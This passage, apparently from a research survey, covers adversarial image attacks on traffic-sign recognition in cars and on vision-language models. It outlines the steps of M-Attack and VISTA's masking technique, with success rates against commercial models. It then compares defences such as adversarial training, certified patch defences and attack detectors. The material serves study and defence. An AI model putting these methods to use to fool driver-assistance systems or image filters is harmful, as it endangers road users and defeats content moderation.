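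In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi and colleagues used a drone-mounted projector to show spoofed traffic signs to a car fitted with Mobileye, a commercial driver-assistance system, which treated them as real. The consequence is fabrication, although the signs were not adversarial patterns. A person would also recognise them as signs, so the attack exploits the system's failure to check whether a sign belongs where it appears.

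Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent attack, DiffSign, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce pictures that resemble street art or logos, and adjusts them until YOLOv5 detects a chosen sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

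Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each combination of sign and position. They tested a false 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a false "children crossing" sign. An observer in the back seat watched the display, and the false sign appeared in 97% of runs. After each run, they drove the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that they would not count a stored sign twice.

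The gap between 97% for appearing attacks and 6.67% for hiding attacks matches what the theory of spatial memorisation predicts. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the attacks differ and Ma and colleagues did not run older appearing attacks on the same cars. The two studies also share two authors, so this evidence includes no independent confirmation of the pattern.

### From Google Cloud Vision to vision-language models

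Commercial image services are easier to test than cars because anyone with an account can send them pictures. Early attempts to transfer a chosen label to such a service mostly failed. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues instead carried out a targeted query attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service returned a varying number of labels, with scores that weren't probabilities, and the full set of possible labels was unknown, so they used their method for models that return only a few classes. They demonstrated the attack on individual examples, which showed that it was possible but not how often it would work.

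Recent tests mostly concern vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. The attacker chooses a target picture instead of a label. For example, the attacker might alter a photograph of a street so that people still see a street but the model describes the target picture, a dog on a beach.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their attack, M-Attack, needs no queries to the victim. It uses three surrogate versions of CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings, and repeats these steps:

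1. Crop a random part of the altered photograph, covering at least half of it, and enlarge the crop to full size.
2. Compare its embedding with that of the target picture on each surrogate.
3. Change the pixels slightly, within the budget, to make the embeddings more alike.

The random cropping matters most, because it makes many different parts of the photograph resemble the target, so the perturbation contains recognisable details of it. When Li and colleagues matched the whole photograph to the whole target without cropping, the two images were most similar on the surrogate models, but the attack transferred worst. They also found that the perturbations in earlier failed attacks resembled evenly spread noise, and that about 20% of the victim models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

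In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) retested M-Attack on newer models, along with a related method, FOA-Attack, and their own attack, VISTA. They used 100 pairs of photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, no queries to the victim | 93% | 81% | 64% |
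| VISTA, 121 queries to the victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The attacks' success rates on GPT-5 and Gemini differ too little to be meaningful with 100 pairs, but those on Claude differ widely. VISTA covers parts of the photograph with grey squares and records how a model's answers change, much as BlackCAtt does with detectors. It then concentrates the perturbation on the parts that affected the answers most. Without this step, its success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. Using an open model, Qwen3-VL, to find the important parts worked nearly as well as using the victim itself. Claude was therefore vulnerable to some transfer attacks, even though M-Attack failed on it.

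In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FTE, extended FOA-Attack by varying brightness and colour during the search. They report that the new version consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and commercial models.

Newer models may be harder to fool in some tests. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions, then asked small commercial models whether each pair matched. The small GPT-5 models were more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. The task was untargeted, so this result can't be compared directly with the rates at which attacks made models describe a chosen target. The paper also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has released newer models since.

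### How close a description has to be

A description can partly match the target, whereas a classifier either returns the chosen label or doesn't. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had the victim model describe the altered photograph and the target picture, then used a language model to score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the score was at least 0.3. They also report results at stricter thresholds for VISTA with queries to the victim model.

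| Minimum similarity | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Depending on the threshold, attacks on GPT-5 count as successful almost every time or in only about a quarter of cases. Human judgement gives some support to the low threshold of 0.3. Three people assessed 300 answers without seeing the scores, and by majority vote 77.7% matched the intended target, compared with 79.3% under that threshold.

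The same results can also be scored by keywords, a measure that Li and colleagues introduced to reduce the role of subjective judgement. Each target picture has three keywords, and the score is the number that the answer mentions or implies. If the keywords were "dog", "beach" and "ball", an answer about a dog in a garden would match one. Under VISTA's attack, GPT-5's answers matched at least one keyword in 91% of cases but all three in only 22%.

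The attack's success depends on the perturbation budget as well as the threshold. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved the budget to 8/255, VISTA's success rate at the 0.3 threshold fell to 82% on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and at most 5% on Claude. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. The high rates on commercial models therefore apply to fairly large perturbations.

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

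In the car tests, an attack succeeded if a symbol was missing from the display or a false one appeared on it. If the system only informs the driver, a stop sign missing from the display causes harm only when the driver also overlooks the real sign and relies on the display. If the car adjusts its speed to the signs it recognises, a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make it brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision, as Ma and colleagues warn. Their tests on production cars did not measure braking.

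In a driving simulator test with false stop signs, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, whereas SIB and another older attack never did. The detector recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. A momentary detection is enough to put a false sign into memory, but it has to come early enough for the car to act on it.

For image services, researchers typically asked the model to describe a picture and then scored the text. How someone uses the description determines whether an error does harm and which success rate matters. If a website uses a vision-language model to block pictures of weapons, an attacker only needs a description that doesn't mention the weapon, so the untargeted rate matters. An attacker who wants a shop's system to list a cheap watch as a particular expensive model needs a specific description, so the targeted rate matters. The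 two rates can differ widely. On Claude 3.5, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a fooling rate of 67% and a targeted success rate of 26% for its own method, and 52% and 7% for M-Attack.

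## What defence experiments show for each kind of failure

A defence against one kind of failure may not stop the others, so defenders have reason to sort attacks by consequence. According to *LipSSD* (2026), which presents a detector designed to resist attacks, adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, budget and loss, which may limit its protection against other attacks.

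### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a model the correct answers for attacked images. Winter and colleagues tried it on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models already trained on COCO. They attacked the VOC2007 training photographs, trained the detectors further on these attacked versions, and measured mAP on attacked test photographs. The table shows YOLOv3's scores. EBAD makes the detector mislabel objects (here with a budget of 10 or 50), OSFD causes errors of any kind, and PhantomSponges uses one universal perturbation to add false objects.

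| Further training on | No attack | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Unattacked photographs | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
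| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on unattacked VOC photographs alone raised mAP under EBAD 10 from 22.0 to 48.7, so some of the improvement does not come from training on attacked images. The unattacked photographs probably helped because the test photographs come from the same collection.

Training against one objective partly protected against another. Training on EBAD 50 raised mAP under OSFD from 6.6 to 49.4, compared with 69.1 for training on OSFD itself. Training on OSFD protected against EBAD 10 slightly better than training on EBAD 10 did.

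The separate scores for locating objects (APloc) and naming them (CSR) show which errors remained. The table gives how many points each score fell below the same detector's score on unattacked photographs.

| Further training on | Attack | Fall in APloc | Fall in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD 50 | OSFD | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| OSFD | EBAD 50 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Half of each | OSFD | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Half of each | EBAD 50 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

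After training on relabelling alone, the detector still had most trouble locating objects under OSFD, and after training on OSFD alone it had most trouble naming them under EBAD. Training on the mixture reduced both problems.

Winter and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different objectives works better than training on any single attack. Their mixture of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD had no serious weak point, although it was not the best defence against every attack. Its lowest mAP across the eight attacks tested was 64.8, compared with 53.5 for training on OSFD alone and 49.4 for training on EBAD 50 alone. On Faster R-CNN, the mixture reached 62.1 under EBAD 50 and 65.8 under OSFD. Training on OSFD alone gave 51.5 under EBAD 50 and 67.4 under OSFD, while training on EBAD 50 alone gave 64.5 and 33.7.

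It is less clear that the difference in objectives was the cause. EBAD 50 also has a much larger budget than OSFD, and the mixture included the attacks used in the test. When Winter and colleagues replaced the EBAD share with CAA, another relabelling attack, mAP under EBAD 50 was only 58.4. Adding a second objective therefore helped, but less than adding the strong attack used in the test.

Mixing unattacked photographs into the training set weakened the defence much more than it improved results on unattacked photographs. When CAA images made up only a quarter of the set, mAP under OSFD was 23.0, compared with 53.0 when all the images were attacked, and the gain on unattacked photographs was about 2 points.

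The benchmark included no vanishing attack, so these results don't show whether training against relabelling would stop an attacker from hiding a pedestrian. The benchmark also appears to have tested the defended detectors on perturbations made for the undefended ones. An attacker who searched for new perturbations against the defended detector might do better.

### Guarantees against hiding

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a particular object. The proof holds however much the attacker knows, so it covers black-box attacks. Two such defences protect detectors against patches that hide objects. A patch is a small region whose pixels the attacker can set to any values.

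*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second model depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most about 8 by 8 of its 48 by 48 features. If the second model finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert. If the detector has a box that the second model missed, the system keeps the box, so the weaker second model rarely worsens normal results.

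To certify a pedestrian, Xiang and Mittal set the evidence from all affected features to zero for every permitted patch position, which is the worst an attacker could do. If enough evidence of the pedestrian remains in every case, no permitted patch can hide the pedestrian without causing an alert.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and covers the area on each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 partly covered copies. An ordinary detector processes the original and all the copies. If a patch is on the left and a pedestrian on the right, some vertical line runs between them, and covering everything to its left removes the patch but leaves the pedestrian. The defence then merges duplicate boxes in a way that provably keeps at least one on the pedestrian.

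The table shows certified recall, the share of real objects that have a guarantee, for a square patch covering 1% of the picture. Both defences used the YOLOR detector.

| Dataset | Defence | Patch far from object | Patch close | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, correct class required | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
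| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, correct class required | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

These rates are minimums, since an object without a guarantee may still be hard to hide. But the guarantees are modest. A box counts as a detection if it covers any part of the object, however small. DetectorGuard counts an alert as a success and does not protect the class label. Both defences assume a single patch. When Xiang and colleagues adapted ObjectSeeker to two patches of half the size, certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1% in a test on 200 VOC images.

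Requiring the correct class lowered ObjectSeeker's score by only about 3 percentage points, so one guarantee can cover hiding and some mislabelling. The guarantee does not cover fabrication, which the design may make easier. ObjectSeeker adds boxes that the detector finds on any of the covered copies, so a patch might only need to create a convincing false stop sign on one of them. Spatial memorisation in cars has the same trade-off between hiding and fabrication. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system that uses DetectorGuard could try to cause false alerts.

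Xiang and Mittal suggest a defence against false objects, in which a robust classifier re-examines each box and deletes those it classifies as background, but they offer no proof for it. They prioritise hiding attacks because a car that mistakes an oncoming vehicle for a pedestrian can still stop, while a car that detects nothing can't. This is a good reason to sort failures by consequence, although it doesn't apply to speed-limit signs, where the class matters.

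### Flagging attacked images

Some defences try to recognise an attack without changing the detector's answers. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) report results for each failure separately in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*. Their detector represents each class by a string of binary digits instead of a single score, and predicts each digit separately. With four classes, the strings could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001, any two of which differ in exactly two places. An output close to 1000 matches no class or blend of classes, and such contradictions suggest an attack.

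They tested this on Faster R-CNN with the white-box TOG attacks, using budgets from 0.25 to 16. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that the method gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 50. Feature squeezing is an older method that compares the detector's output for the original image with its output for simplified copies.

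| Attack | Digit contradictions | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 93.9 | 81.0 |
| Fabrication | 94.7 | 82.1 |
| Mislabelling | 93.8 | 80.9 |
| Vanishing | 70.6 | 83.5 |

The new method was much better than feature squeezing at spotting three of the four attacks, but clearly worse at spotting vanishing. A likely reason is that it relies on contradictions that come from the class predictions, and an attack that pushes everything cleanly towards "background" leaves few of them. Feature squeezing doesn't need contradictions. It can raise a warning when a pedestrian reappears in a simplified copy of the image, but it needs three times as much computation. A single average over the four attacks would have hidden the new method's weakness against vanishing, which may be the most important failure for a car. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who knew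 about the defence and tried to avoid contradictions.

Context-consistency checks look for objects that don't fit their surroundings. Winter and colleagues describe one called SCEME, which has a separate autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with larger errors when the input is unlike its training data. SCEME summarises the surroundings of each detected object and passes the summary to the autoencoder for the object's reported class. If an attack makes the detector label a car on a busy road as a boat, the "boat" autoencoder should reconstruct the road scene poorly, and the large error can be used to detect the attack.

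Checking whether detected objects fit the scene works better against mislabelling and fabrication than against vanishing, because a vanished pedestrian leaves no detected object to check. The rest of the scene usually remains plausible too, since many streets have no pedestrians. A check could still detect the loss if it also examined regions that the detector had classified as background. Against mislabelling, how well the check works depends largely on which wrong label the object receives. A speed-limit sign fits a road junction about as well as the stop sign it replaced, so an attacker who chooses the label can choose one that raises little suspicion. Attacks that keep the whole scene consistent, such as GLOW (2024), weaken these checks.

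### One pattern on many images

Winter and colleagues also tested adversarial training with a universal perturbation, PhantomSponges. This training raised YOLOv3's mAP under PhantomSponges from 63.7 to 73.0, more than any other training set did, but raised it only to 27.3 under OSFD. The training images all carried the same pattern, so the detector may mainly have learned to ignore that pattern, and a different universal perturbation could still work. The mAP scores also don't measure whether the training stopped the attack from slowing the detector.

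Researchers have developed more defences against universal patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven of them in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Each patch was a fixed pattern computed from many images, and the main comparison used patches that hide people. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7 across eleven detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5. NutNet uses a generative model to find parts of the picture that don't resemble ordinary images, and removes them.

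In a smaller test with one patch and YOLOv3, NutNet scored 87.4, ObjectSeeker 69.2 and DetectorGuard 68.5. But NutNet has no guarantee, and Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who design patches with a defence in mind can get past many of the uncertified methods.

For defences that remove patches, the look of the patch can matter more than the failure it causes. SAC, which trains a network to find patches and cut them out, had mixed results against attacks that all aimed at hiding. It raised average precision from 33.9 to 52.4 against a patch that looks like coloured noise, but left it unchanged at 73.5 against a natural-looking patch, which was also a much weaker attack. *DisPatch* (2025) likewise found that SAC helped against one hiding attack but not against two others.

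In principle, removing a patch stops it from adding objects as well as from hiding them. But fabrication patches may be harder to find, because attackers often design them to look like the object they add.

### Repeated queries

An attacker who refines an image through queries has to send many nearly identical versions of it. The defence *Blacklight* checks incoming images for these near-copies. This check does not depend on which error the attacker wants, so it applies to hiding, relabelling and fabrication.

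The attacker's goal still affects how many similar images there are for a defence to find. Square Attack needed far more queries to produce a chosen label than to produce any wrong label. On YOLOv11, it needed the fewest queries to add an object and the most to change a class. These query counts suggest that a defence that needs several similar images before it reacts should catch relabelling more reliably than fabrication, but this is a prediction, not a measured detection rate.

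Attacks that need almost no queries leave little to detect. BASES often reaches a chosen label within a few queries, and a pure transfer attack sends only the finished image. A defence could detect a query-based search for a universal perturbation if it stored earlier queries for long enough, because the attacker sends the same sample of photographs thousands of times. Once the attacker has the perturbation, each new photograph takes only one query, and a check for near-copies has nothing to compare it with.
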